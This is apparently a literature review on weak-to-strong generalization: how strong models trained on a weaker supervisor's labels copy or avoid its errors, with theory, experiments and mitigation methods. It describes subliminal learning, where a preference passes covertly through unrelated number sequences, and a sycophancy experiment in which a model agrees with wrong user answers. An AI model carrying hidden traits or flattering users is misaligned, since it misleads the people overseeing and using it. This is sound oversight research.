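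In Moniri and Hassani's setup, the supervisor starts from random weights and takes one training step on correct labels, which teaches it the easy component but not the hard one. Its errors come from lacking the hard component. The student has already learned the hard component in pretraining, and one training step on the supervisor's labels teaches it the easy component without erasing the hard one. Moniri and Hassani warn that extended training on such labels could make the student forget the hard component, so that it would lack the same component as its supervisor.

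*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* extends the analysis to many training steps. Its student is a two-layer network that predicts a reward made up of several tasks, each depending on one direction in the input. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a small subspace but not identified it. The supervisor is a smaller network that specialises in one task. The main theorem shows that training on the supervisor's labels aligns many of the student's neurons with the direction for that task, and that the number of examples needed depends on the size of the subspace rather than the size of the full input. This is a formal version of elicitation, since the labels help the student find a direction that pretraining had already narrowed down.

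The student also keeps the features it needs for other tasks. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and 128-dimensional subspaces, suitably initialised neurons for the target task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect, while neurons for the other task kept an alignment near 1.0 with theirs. But ordinary finetuning on the target task with direct labels pulled the other task's neurons towards the target, to an alignment of about 0.8.

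This comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because the weakly supervised student chose its own inputs, mostly ones relevant to the task, and trained on a transformed version of the supervisor's output, while the other student received inputs from all directions. The weakly supervised student's proven advantage over its supervisor is that it keeps abilities the specialised supervisor never had. The theorem does not show that the student corrects the supervisor on the target task, because the accuracy it guarantees is limited partly by the supervisor's own error. The analysis also leaves out training of the network's second layer, which turns the features into a reward.

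### Improvement without a stronger student

In all these explanations except the one based on penalties, the student has better knowledge or features than its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that even a difference in penalties is unnecessary. The supervisor and student are linear models with the same features and the same training rule, and neither is trained with a penalty or early stopping. When many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, training selects the smallest weights.

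The student improves on its supervisor because it has fewer labeled examples than weights. It can learn about the supervisor's weights only along the directions its own inputs cover, and it sets the rest to zero. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0.1), the supervisor has learned (1.1, 0.9), and the student sees the supervisor's output for the single input (1, 0). The student learns (1.1, 0). It inherits the supervisor's small error in the first weight but not the large one in the second. If the true second weight had been 0.9, the student would still have set it to zero and lost a correct value.

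On average, the student's inputs cover directions where the data vary a lot better than directions where they vary little. This helps the student if the supervisor's error is mostly in the poorly covered directions. If the data vary equally in every direction, the student loses signal and error in the same proportion, and the paper's results show no improvement. If the student has at least as many examples as weights, it copies the supervisor exactly.

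When a student beats its supervisor, some of the improvement could come from incomplete copying of the supervisor's noise rather than from anything the student learned in pretraining. One control would be to train a student of the supervisor's size, with the same pretraining, on the same weak labels. If that student also beat the supervisor, greater knowledge could not be the reason.

### Subliminal learning

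A student can also copy its supervisor more easily when both come from the same base model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and finetuned another copy of the same original model on the sequences. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time, and the finetuned copy did so more than 60% of the time. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

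Their theoretical explanation concerns a teacher and a student that start from identical weights. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. On an input x, its output then differs from the student's by approximately J(x)·δ, where J(x) describes how the output responds to each weight. One small step of training the student to match the teacher, with squared loss and step size η, moves the student's weights by

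η × average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ

The dot product of this movement and δ is η times the average of |J(x)δ|², which cannot be negative. So, to a first approximation, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. A change the teacher acquired in one context, such as a preference for owls, can therefore reach the student through unrelated data.

Under the misfit theorem, a student that shares its teacher's starting weights would not filter out the teacher's errors. It can make exactly the change to its weights that the teacher made, so it can reproduce the teacher's function, errors included. This argument does not apply to most weak-to-strong experiments, because a supervisor and student of different sizes cannot share starting weights, even when both belong to one family. That fits Goel and colleagues' finding that students repeated avoidable errors at nearly the same rate whether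 or not the supervisor came from their own family. The argument would apply if researchers made the weak supervisor by finetuning a copy of the strong model to perform badly.

### What changes when the whole model is finetuned

Full finetuning of a language model breaks several assumptions behind these results:

| Assumption | Where it is used | Under full finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| The learnable functions form a convex set | Misfit theorem | Generally fails, since one network usually cannot reproduce the average of two networks' outputs exactly |
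| The student's features stay fixed | Li and Cai; the ridge regression results | Fails, unless the weights move so little that the model behaves like a linear one |
| Training finds the best possible fit | Misfit theorem | Often fails, especially when researchers stop training early |
| The loss is squared error | Misfit theorem; Li and Cai | Usually fails, because classifiers train with cross-entropy |

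The last assumption is the easiest to relax. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the misfit result to a wider family of distances that includes KL divergence, which is closely related to cross-entropy. The assumption of fixed features is sometimes a fair approximation. Moniri and Hassani point to evidence that finetuning a large pretrained model often changes its features very little. But they note that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains from finetuning whole models than from training only a linear layer, and a theory with fixed features cannot explain that difference.

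A more serious difficulty is that a large network may be able to represent its supervisor's function exactly. The best fit to the weak labels is then the supervisor itself, the misfit is zero, and the student filters out nothing. If a finetuned language model still corrects its supervisor, the limit on copying must come from how it trains: the number of examples, when training stops, or a tendency to settle on solutions close to the pretrained weights. Distillation experiments by Stanton and colleagues support this view, because the students failed to match teachers that they could have matched perfectly.

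Lang and colleagues' theorem is easier to apply to a fully finetuned language model than results that assume a linear student or a best possible fit. It requires only that the trained student treats most inputs like their neighbours and that the data satisfy an expansion condition. Researchers could test both requirements by paraphrasing questions whose weak labels are known to be wrong. Lang and colleagues measured only expansion, and only for linear classifiers on fixed features.

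## Whether copying grows with more data and larger students

If a large student can represent its supervisor exactly, only its training can stop it from copying every error. Training in most experiments is brief. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, uses 4,000 weak labels and a single epoch to avoid overfitting. The students in such experiments copy only some of their supervisor's errors, but they might copy all of them if they were larger or trained on more labels.

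### The argument that imitation wins in the end

Burns and colleagues need only a sentence to predict perfect imitation from unlimited data. The alignment researcher Abram Demski (2025), in *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, spells out more of the reasoning. In full, the argument needs four premises:

1. No function fits the weak labels better than the supervisor's own.
2. The student can represent that function.
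3. The labels cover every kind of input that matters, so any function that differs from the supervisor's eventually fits worse.
4. Training finds the function that fits best.

If all four hold, the student ends up giving its supervisor's answers, right or wrong, and PGR is zero. Pretraining can change how many labels this takes, but not the result. Demski expects the student to imitate its supervisor once the gap between the models is wide enough, because a much stronger student can more easily represent whatever its supervisor does.

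The supervisor's function fits its own labels best by definition, but the student may be unable to represent it. The results of Li and Cai already assume unlimited weak labels, and their student still filters out every error that its features cannot express. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, show what happens on the way to that limit. They treat finetuning as linear regression on fixed features, and study the part of the supervisor's error that comes from noise in its own training labels. If the supervisor trained on n noisy labels and the student on N weak ones, the student's share of this error is proportional to

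overlap/n + (student features/N) × (supervisor features − overlap)/n

where "overlap" measures how many feature directions the two models share. The supervisor's own error is proportional to its number of features divided by n.

If the supervisor uses 100 features and 1,000 training labels, the student uses 50 features, and the overlap is 20, the supervisor's error is 0.1. The student's error is 0.028 with 500 weak labels, 0.021 with 5,000 and 0.02 with an unlimited number. In this example, more weak labels reduce the student's error, and the student inherits only part of the supervisor's. If the student's features included all of the supervisor's, the overlap would be 100 and the student would inherit the full 0.1. Dong and colleagues illustrate low overlap with a supervisor that recognises car brands by the cars' design and a student that recognises them by the logo. The supervisor's mistakes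 about design look like random noise to a student that relies on logos.

Training may also deliberately keep the student from fitting the supervisor's labels as closely as it could. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses models with random features and a penalty on large weights. It finds settings in which the student's error shrinks with more data as fast as any method can guarantee, even though the supervisor's error doesn't shrink at all.

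*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) attributes the problem to how the student uses the labels. In the paper's theoretical setting, training on weak labels gives a biased estimate of the right function, but a different procedure converges to that function as the number of samples from the two models grows. The paper leaves open how to get the same guarantee with a method practical for language models.

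### Demski's coin-flip example

A student can have all of its supervisor's hypotheses, and more, and still be unable to imitate it. In Demski's example, the supervisor thinks a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. It therefore predicts heads with probability 0.5. Labels sampled one at a time from this prediction will be a mixture such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails.

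The student shares its supervisor's two hypotheses and has some others. The mixed labels rule out both shared hypotheses, so the student can imitate its supervisor only if it also has the hypothesis that the coin is fair, which isn't guaranteed. If its only other hypothesis were that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, it would keep predicting a 60% chance of heads no matter how many labels it saw.

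The supervisor's behaviour comes from averaging over its hypotheses, and the student needs a single hypothesis that reproduces the average. Demski compares this to emulating an old games console, which takes far more computing power than the console had. A strong enough student could still represent the average, so the unlimited-data argument still applies in this example, but only to such a student.

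One reader objected that this supervisor would never produce a mixed sequence, because its first flip would determine which hypothesis it follows from then on. That is true of a single continuous sequence, but in weak-to-strong experiments the supervisor labels each question without seeing its other labels, which is closer to Demski's version. The example is less realistic about the student, because a neural network can easily output a probability of 0.5. A real student's difficulty is therefore in matching the supervisor's pattern of answers across thousands of questions.

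Demski is also puzzled that students beat their supervisors at all. A student that cannot predict its supervisor's errors could still learn how often they occur and make random errors at the same rate. This would happen if the student sampled its answers, but not if it always gave the answer it considered more likely.

### The labels against the prior

Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, describe in Bayesian terms how a student comes to learn the truth or imitate its supervisor, and Demski gives a similar account. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is how probable it considers each hypothesis before seeing any data, and updates those probabilities with each label. Pretraining gives the student a prior that favours the truth, while the labels favour the supervisor's rules of thumb. The EleutherAI researchers point out that weak-to-strong generalization then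 depends on the student not being too good at lowering its training loss.

An invented example shows how the two trade off. Take a two-way task with yes-or-no labels from a supervisor that is 80% accurate. The student weighs two hypotheses. The truth hypothesis expects each label to match the correct answer with probability 0.8. The simulator hypothesis predicts the supervisor's label directly and is right 95% of the time. The average log probability that each gives to a label is

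truth: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

simulator: 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ −0.20

Each label therefore favours the simulator by about 0.30 nats, where one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the simulator starts with a handicap of 100 nats, it catches up after about 330 labels. With a handicap of 10 nats, it needs about 33. The numbers change a great deal with how well the student can predict its supervisor:

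| Supervisor's labels that the simulator predicts | Advantage per label | Labels to use up 100 nats | Labels to use up 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.30 nats | about 330 | about 33 |
| 90% | 0.18 nats | about 570 | about 57 |
| 85% | 0.08 nats | about 1,290 | about 129 |
| 82% | 0.03 nats | about 3,450 | about 345 |
| 80% | none | never | never |

The bottom row corresponds to random errors, which no amount of data makes worth simulating.

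The students of Goel and colleagues trained on up to 5,000 weak labels and still avoided most of the errors that their ceilings avoided. A simulator with 95% accuracy would lose after 5,000 labels only if its handicap exceeded 1,500 nats. Either the handicap was that large or the students predicted their supervisors with much less than 95% accuracy, and both are plausible. A handicap of 100 nats corresponds to only 144 bits, and a description of a small language model's mistakes could easily be longer. A rule such as "wrong on long prompts" needs far fewer bits, which is consistent with how quickly students learned errors of that kind.

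The calculation is a guide to which factors matter, not a forecast of label counts. A real student can copy some of its supervisor's habits and not others, so it isn't limited to two complete hypotheses. Finetuning also isn't Bayesian updating, and how far each label moves the student depends on the learning rate.

### Experiments that vary the number of labels

The clearest test at scale comes from distillation. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch only to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. One experiment varied the training text from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens and included students larger than their teachers. A larger student could predict real text better than its teacher when training text was limited, but with enough text the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's.

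Busbridge and colleagues use the same reasoning as the unlimited-data argument to explain why the student returns to the teacher's level. A larger student can represent the teacher's function, and enough of the teacher's outputs determine that function. They add that this does not explain why the student outperforms the teacher before then.

This is strong evidence that the limit is real for language models, but it doesn't show how close ordinary weak-to-strong finetuning comes to it. These students had no pretraining that could bias them toward the truth. They also received the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities at each token, which carries much more information about the teacher than one probability per science question.

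The effect of more data also depends on the form of the labels. Busbridge and colleagues also trained small students on only the teacher's most likely next token. Those students were overconfident, and training on more tokens worsened their calibration, whereas students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities became better calibrated with more tokens. The teachers were well calibrated, so copying them more closely improved the students' calibration.

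Smaller experiments find that a supervisor's errors do little harm until the student has many labels. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) trained image classifiers on labels from a teacher that had learned from 5,000 or 10,000 correctly labeled photographs. The paper reports that a student with fewer than half as many examples as its teacher did as well when trained on the teacher's labels as when trained on correct ones. The shortage of examples seems to limit such a student's accuracy more than the teacher's mistakes do.

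*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) compares three amounts of data in small image-style networks, with a supervisor trained on 5,000 correct labels. With 75 weak labels, the student memorised them and failed to beat its supervisor. With 2,000, it beat its supervisor, even after 2,000 passes over the data. The third student had 20,000 labels, and *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) summarises the finding for such abundant data as a benefit from early stopping. Repeating a small set of labels thus seems to carry less risk of copying than adding new ones, probably because a student can memorise individual wrong labels without learning the pattern behind them.

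Burns and colleagues also gave students only five weakly labeled examples, placed in the prompt. Averaged over seven language tasks, the largest students did about as well as or better than the same models after plain finetuning on all the weak labels. Five labels can indicate the task but reveal little about the supervisor's pattern of errors. Small students did poorly this way, presumably because they had less knowledge for the prompt to elicit.

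*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a mathematical account of why an intermediate number of labels can be best. It analyses two identical linear models, and also a student with more random features than its supervisor. The outcome depends on whether weak labels, student features or input dimensions are fewest.

| Smallest quantity | Effect of more weak labels | When the student beats its supervisor |
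|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | They bring in useful signal, but eventually too much of the supervisor's error | Only within a limited range of label counts |
| Student features | They reduce the noise in the student's estimate | Only if the student has enough features |
| Input dimensions | None | Never, because it copies the supervisor exactly |

In this model, the student copies its supervisor perfectly only if it is large and has many labels. If only one of these increases, the other still limits what the student copies. The paper presents the results of Busbridge and colleagues as the same rise and fall in trained language models, though its proofs cover only linear functions of the input.

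### Why larger students may copy less for now

If the unlimited-data argument is right, larger students will eventually imitate their supervisors better. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that strong models overfit to wrong labels in mathematics because of their ability to fit data. But larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

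The Bayesian example is compatible with both. Suppose a smaller student knows only 70% of the right answers, and its mistakes are unrelated to its supervisor's. Its own answers then match 62% of the labels instead of 80%, and the simulator's advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.47 nats per label. A more knowledgeable student therefore needs more labels before it copies. But a student that already knows every answer can still get better at predicting the supervisor. If the simulator's accuracy rose from 95% to 99%, its advantage would grow from 0.30 to 0.44 nats. Error agreement could therefore fall as students get larger and later rise, though Burns and colleagues saw no such rise over the sizes they tested.

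Several explanations would reconcile their trend with the argument, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The students had too few labels to learn the errors | In a single epoch, error agreement on new questions rises with the number of labels, and rises faster for larger students |
| The students trained for too few epochs | Error agreement on new questions rises with more passes over the same labels |
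| The supervisor's outputs were absent from pretraining | Adding such outputs to pretraining raises error agreement at the same number of labels |
| Larger students simply know more | Students of every size repeat avoidable errors at the same rate |

The distillation results support the idea that the students had too few labels, but Busbridge and colleagues did not compare error agreement across sizes. The evidence on the number of epochs is mixed. In the reward modelling experiments of Yao, Yang and colleagues, accuracy fell towards the supervisor's with further training, but in *From Linear to Nonlinear* the student was still more accurate than its supervisor after 2,000 passes. Demski conjectures that GPT-4 could easily have learned to mimic the finetuned GPT-2-level supervisor if its pretraining data had included much of that supervisor's text. Researchers could test this with small open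 models.

Knowledge has the most direct support. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the student's size fixed and varied how much pretraining it had received. They used 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with supervisors of about 1 billion parameters. They trained only a final linear layer of each student, for one epoch on weak labels, to predict which of two responses is more helpful or harmless.

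Students taken from early in pretraining, including roughly the first 15 checkpoints of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. Later checkpoints did, and accuracy then levelled off. The accuracy of a linear probe trained for the task on a checkpoint's features predicted this success better than the checkpoint's pretraining loss did. Since model size was constant, the improvement must have come from what the models had learned. These results show that pretraining helps students outperform their supervisor, but error agreement was not reported, so we can't tell which errors the students stopped copying.

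In a simulation by Yao, Wang and colleagues, a student with a good starting point quickly became more accurate than its supervisor, then slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's error over 2,000 training steps. A student with a poor starting point never overtook its supervisor. Good pretraining seems to have delayed the copying but not prevented it.

Busbridge and colleagues, by contrast, studied students with no pretrained knowledge. A given student always matched a weaker teacher's probabilities more closely than a stronger teacher's. Many of these students were smaller than their teachers, which limits the comparison. Still, the result suggests that a capability gap alone does not make a weak model hard to imitate, and that pretrained students diverge from its errors because of what they already know.

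### Limiting the supervisor's total influence

Demski proposes that the student update less strongly on each label. An ordinary Bayesian update treats a label as certain and rules out everything inconsistent with it. A softer update, called virtual evidence, might only double the odds of the labeled answer. Odds of 2 to 1 would become 4 to 1, raising the probability from 67% to 80%.

Softer updates only slow the copying, because enough of them add up to any amount of evidence. Demski therefore also wants to limit the total evidence. Each new label from the supervisor should get less weight than the one before, with the weights shrinking fast enough that their sum stays finite.

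In the invented example, suppose each label counts for 1% less than the previous one. Even an unlimited number of labels then counts for only as much as 100 full labels, or about 30 nats in the simulator's favour. That is enough to overcome a handicap of 10 nats but not one of 100.

The limit also has to leave enough evidence to identify the task. Suppose an unrelated rule that matches the labels half the time starts 5 nats ahead of the truth. The truth gains about 0.19 nats on this rule per label, so it needs about 26 labels to catch up. If the simulator's handicap is 10 nats, the simulator overtakes the truth after about 33 labels, so the limit would have to be between 26 and 33 labels' worth of evidence. Nobody knows how to measure these handicaps in a real model, and Demski does not say in the post how to set the limit.

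*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) gives some practical support for trusting weaker supervisors less. In its distillation experiments, a student with 1.7 billion parameters was pretrained on a mixture of the real next token and a teacher's predictions, with the teacher given between 20% and 100% of the weight. With teachers of 0.7 billion parameters, the student predicted held-out text from the same source best at 20%, the lowest weight tested, however long the teacher had trained. With well-trained teachers of 8 billion parameters, the best weight was 80%. At low weights, even some teachers that were smaller and less trained than the student improved its average accuracy on other tasks.

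With a fixed share, the teacher's evidence still grows with every token, so its total influence is not limited. The student also had real text to correct the teacher's errors, whereas a weak-to-strong student has only its prior. If that prior is wrong about something, limiting the supervisor's influence also preserves the mistake.

Demski acknowledges that the formal details are unfinished, including how to measure the amount of evidence in a label. The proposal also gives no additional reason to expect superhuman performance or generalization to unfamiliar kinds of input. Demski argues that if weak labels mainly draw out what the student learned in pretraining, the student can at best roughly match the best performance in its pretraining data, which in many domains is that of top human experts.

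## Training methods that reduce copying

Demski's limit on a supervisor's total influence remains a proposal, but researchers have tested several other ways to keep a student from learning its supervisor's errors. The best known is Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, which reduces the supervisor's influence on each example by mixing the weak label with the student's own answer.

### The confidence loss

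In plain finetuning, the student's loss on an example is CE(f, w), the cross-entropy between its own probability f and the weak label w. The confidence loss adds a second target:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h)

Here h is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if f is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise, and α is the weight on that answer. The two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with a mixed target:

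loss = CE(f, (1 − α) · w + α · h)

Suppose the weak label is 0.3, the student's prediction is 0.8 and the weight is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, h is 1 and the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Training moves the student from 0.8 towards 0.65, which is still a yes, whereas plain finetuning would move it towards 0.3, which is a no. With a weight of 0.75, the target would be 0.825, and the student would become slightly more confident in an answer that its supervisor rejects. Once the weight reaches 0.5, no weak label can put the target on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's answer, so the student changes its answer only because of what it learns from other examples.

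The student therefore has to learn the task before its own answers count for much. Burns and colleagues raised the weight on those answers from zero to 0.75 for the largest students, and to 0.5 for the others, over the first fifth of training. They also reset the threshold for each batch so that half of the examples were above it. This keeps the student from drifting towards the same answer for every example, but it requires knowing roughly how common each answer is and is practical only when there are few possible answers.

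With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller students slightly worse. On some datasets it had little effect or hurt performance, for example when the supervisor and student were close in size or when larger models did worse even with correct labels.

Students trained this way agreed with their supervisors considerably less, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues show this drop in error agreement only as a graph, but a hypothetical example suggests how large it could be. If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, raising PGR from 25% to 80% would add 16.5 points of accuracy. If that gain came entirely from items the supervisor gets wrong, error agreement would fall by about 41 points. The students also learned fewer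 errors late in training. When the gap between the models was large, stopping at peak accuracy improved PGR by only about 5 points, compared with about 15 under plain finetuning.

The confidence loss can also entrench the student's own mistakes, because it reinforces the student's answer even when it is wrong. If a correct weak label is 0.8 and the student's prediction is 0.3, the target at a weight of 0.5 is 0.4, so the student keeps its wrong answer. The method helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the ceiling was right in about 78% of the cases where only one of the supervisor and the ceiling was right. That share should be closer to half for models of similar ability, which is consistent with the method's poor results when the ability gap is small.

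The student's early answers may also be copies of the supervisor's. This probably explains why the loss barely helped when the prompt stated the supervisor's answer. If the student learns to repeat that answer while the weight is still low, the loss will reinforce the copying once the weight rises.

### Tests on smaller models

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports that the confidence loss, at a weight of 0.2, helped models from the GPT-2 series only slightly. Reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the student's prediction and the weak label in the loss, consistently beat standard cross-entropy. When the supervisor is close to guessing, its label is near 0.5. Standard cross-entropy would then pull a confident student back towards 0.5, while the reverse version has little effect on the student's prediction.

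*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) finetuned GPT-4o-mini as the strong model. Because its weights were not available for custom training, the paper approximated the confidence loss by including each training question twice, once with the weak model's answer and once with the strong model's own answer. This raised accuracy but weakened the transfer of the style that the supervisor was supposed to teach.

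EleutherAI tried a wider range of changes, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. The researchers used 25 language datasets but set aside four on which supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect. On the remaining 21, the student always beat its supervisor, but none of the changes reliably increased the gain:

| Change to training | Result |
|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets |
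| The same loss without rounding the student's answer | No convincing gain |
| Training only on examples the student is unsure about | No convincing gain |
| Having the student relabel its training data for a fresh copy of itself, twice | No consistent gain |
| Dropping the roughly 10% of weak labels that a probe on the student's internal state most strongly contradicts | Worse overall |
| Replacing the weak labels with the probe's predictions | Worse overall |
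| Using the probe itself in place of a finetuned student | Worse overall |

Even the result for the confidence loss was not statistically significant. A one-sided paired t-test gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is less sensitive to extreme values, gave p = 0.079. Winning on 16 or more of 21 datasets would happen only 1.3% of the time if each were a coin flip. But the t-test and Wilcoxon test also depend on the size of each difference, so the wins were probably small compared with some of the losses. One fairly good result is also less surprising when several changes are tested.

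EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. The models may also have been too small to benefit, since Burns and colleagues saw little effect from the confidence loss at comparable sizes. The filters and relabeling also likely had less room to help, because EleutherAI used the confidence loss by default in experiments that didn't compare losses, which already gave the students some protection against copying.

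EleutherAI expects that after many rounds of relabeling, the student will settle on whatever function is most salient to it, even if it is unrelated to the task. Each round would remove more of the supervisor's influence, including the part that identifies the task.

Burns and colleagues also tried standard ways to restrain a model during finetuning, including stronger penalties on large weights and updates limited to a small number of parameters, but saw no significant gains. They note that such restraints could matter more for a student that imitates its supervisor well.

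Two other methods helped on particular tasks. In chess, Burns and colleagues passed labels through two models of intermediate size before the final student, which raised PGR, especially for larger students. This method gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of chatbot conversations without showing it which responses people preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. The extra text probably made the task easier to recognise, so the gain may come more from a better starting point than from reduced copying of label errors.

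### Removing labels that are probably wrong

The simplest way to filter out wrong labels before training is to keep only those the supervisor assigns with the most confidence. Burns and colleagues kept the most confident 5 to 20% of labels in each class and found that this helped when weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were around 70 to 80% accurate. Confident labels can still be wrong, and filtering leaves the student with less training data.

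Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a separate small network to predict whether the supervisor's answer is correct, using the supervisor's internal state at the end of the answer. They train it on a dataset where the correct answers are known, then use it to filter labels on other datasets with the same task format. When they applied a filter trained on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, to science and commonsense questions, about 98% of the labels it kept were correct. The share was about 95% on chess puzzles, but only 69% on one set of hard mathematics problems.

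The table gives accuracy in percent for several of the students. Every training set for a given task had the same number of examples.

| Task | Student | Supervisor | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
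| Chess | OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess | Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's accuracy. By their measure, filtering raised OLMo2-13B's recovery on general knowledge from 12% to 96%. Performance gap recovered (PGR), which is measured from the supervisor's accuracy, rose only from 0.83 to 0.99 because the untrained student already scored 73.8%, far above its supervisor.

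On chess, much of the gain from filtering seems to come from which puzzles are kept, rather than from avoiding label errors. Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the 4.7% of labels marked wrong in the filtered set with the official best moves. Qwen3-14B then scored 43.6%, slightly below its 44.1% with the original weak labels. A chess engine rated many of the supposedly wrong moves as stronger than the official ones. Training on correct labels for unfiltered puzzles gave only 39.9%, so the choice of puzzles helped even when the labels were correct. The filter favours easier puzzles, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the result for large students. When the researchers matched the difficulty without filtering for correctness, Qwen3-14B scored only 35.9%.

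This filter worked, unlike EleutherAI's, perhaps because it was trained on correct answers. Its main limitation is that it needs those answers from a related task that people can grade. It also worked less well when the task format changed, and it uses the supervisor's internal state, which isn't available when the supervisor is human.

Filtering labels only by correctness may also be misguided, because some wrong labels do a student no harm. Choosing among several supervisors by the errors a student will inherit requires some correct labels. For linear students, Li and Cai prove that with k supervisors, those labels need to determine at most k − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student has. A small set of correct labels might therefore be very useful.

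### Weak models as critics and guides

Other methods don't use the weak model's answers as training targets, so its wrong answers never become labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the strong model writes an answer, the weak model criticises it, and the strong model revises it. The weak model only has to point the strong model in a useful direction, for example by identifying a missed condition.

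Jin and colleagues first tested this without training. With 16 attempts per problem, they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Phi-4-14B was the strong model and the much smaller Phi-4-mini the critic:

| Critique | Instruction following (IFEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Written for each answer | 90.8% | 90.4% |
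| One critique chosen at random, reused for every answer | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| One critique that had spoiled a correct answer, where available, reused for every answer | 88.0% | 83.3% |

On instruction following, scores rose 10 points even with bad critiques, so much of the benefit may come from revision itself, though the experiment did not test revision without a critique. Critique quality mattered more on the science test, where bad critiques lowered the score from 74.8% to 68.2% with four attempts per problem, so a weak critic can still pass on mistakes.

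Jin and colleagues kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. They trained the strong model to reproduce, without the critique, the token probabilities it gave with the critique. Average accuracy over eight answers rose from 61.60% to 68.74% on instruction following and from 38.22% to 42.67% on a separate set of science questions. These scores come from the best checkpoints, and the science score had fallen to 39.26% by the last epoch. The researchers did not measure error agreement, and their filter requires correct answers.

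Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, use the weak model only to speed up the student's learning. A program checks the student's answers, and ordinary reinforcement learning turns the results into an update g. The researchers compare the weak model's token preferences before and after its own reinforcement learning, which gives a direction d of length 1. They then replace g with

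g + λ · (g · d) · d

where λ is a positive strength. If g is (3, −2), d is (1, 0) and λ is 1, the new update is (6, −2). The weak model can enlarge one part of the update but cannot reverse it, and when g is zero the new update is zero too. Its errors can therefore affect how quickly the student learns, but they don't give the student a different target.

In tests where a smaller model guided a larger one, the student reached the weak model's level with 33 to 67% fewer updates than with reinforcement learning alone. Students trained to match the weak model levelled off soon after catching up. Park and colleagues also found that their students' responses stayed closer in style to those of models trained without a weak teacher than to the teachers' own. This is some evidence of reduced copying, although similar style is a poor guide to shared errors. The method depends on a program that can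 check answers, so it doesn't help with tasks that nobody can verify.

### Labeling the quality of oversight

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) keeps the faulty feedback but states in each training prompt how biased or suggestible the evaluator is. When the model is used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. If the model has learned how the rewarded answer depends on the description, it may extrapolate to the better evaluator and avoid reproducing the known faults.

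In an experiment on addition, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit sum, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to say whether it is correct. When the user is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s measures the evaluator's suggestibility and ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. If those values are evenly spread, honesty and agreement earn the same on average, so the reward doesn't favor honesty for a model that isn't told s, but a model that is told s can learn that honesty earns more when s is below 1.

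The researchers then tested the models with a description of an evaluator who could not be swayed. The model trained with accurate descriptions accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without them and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. But the results varied widely between runs, and in three of nine, training did not overcome the model's original tendency to agree.

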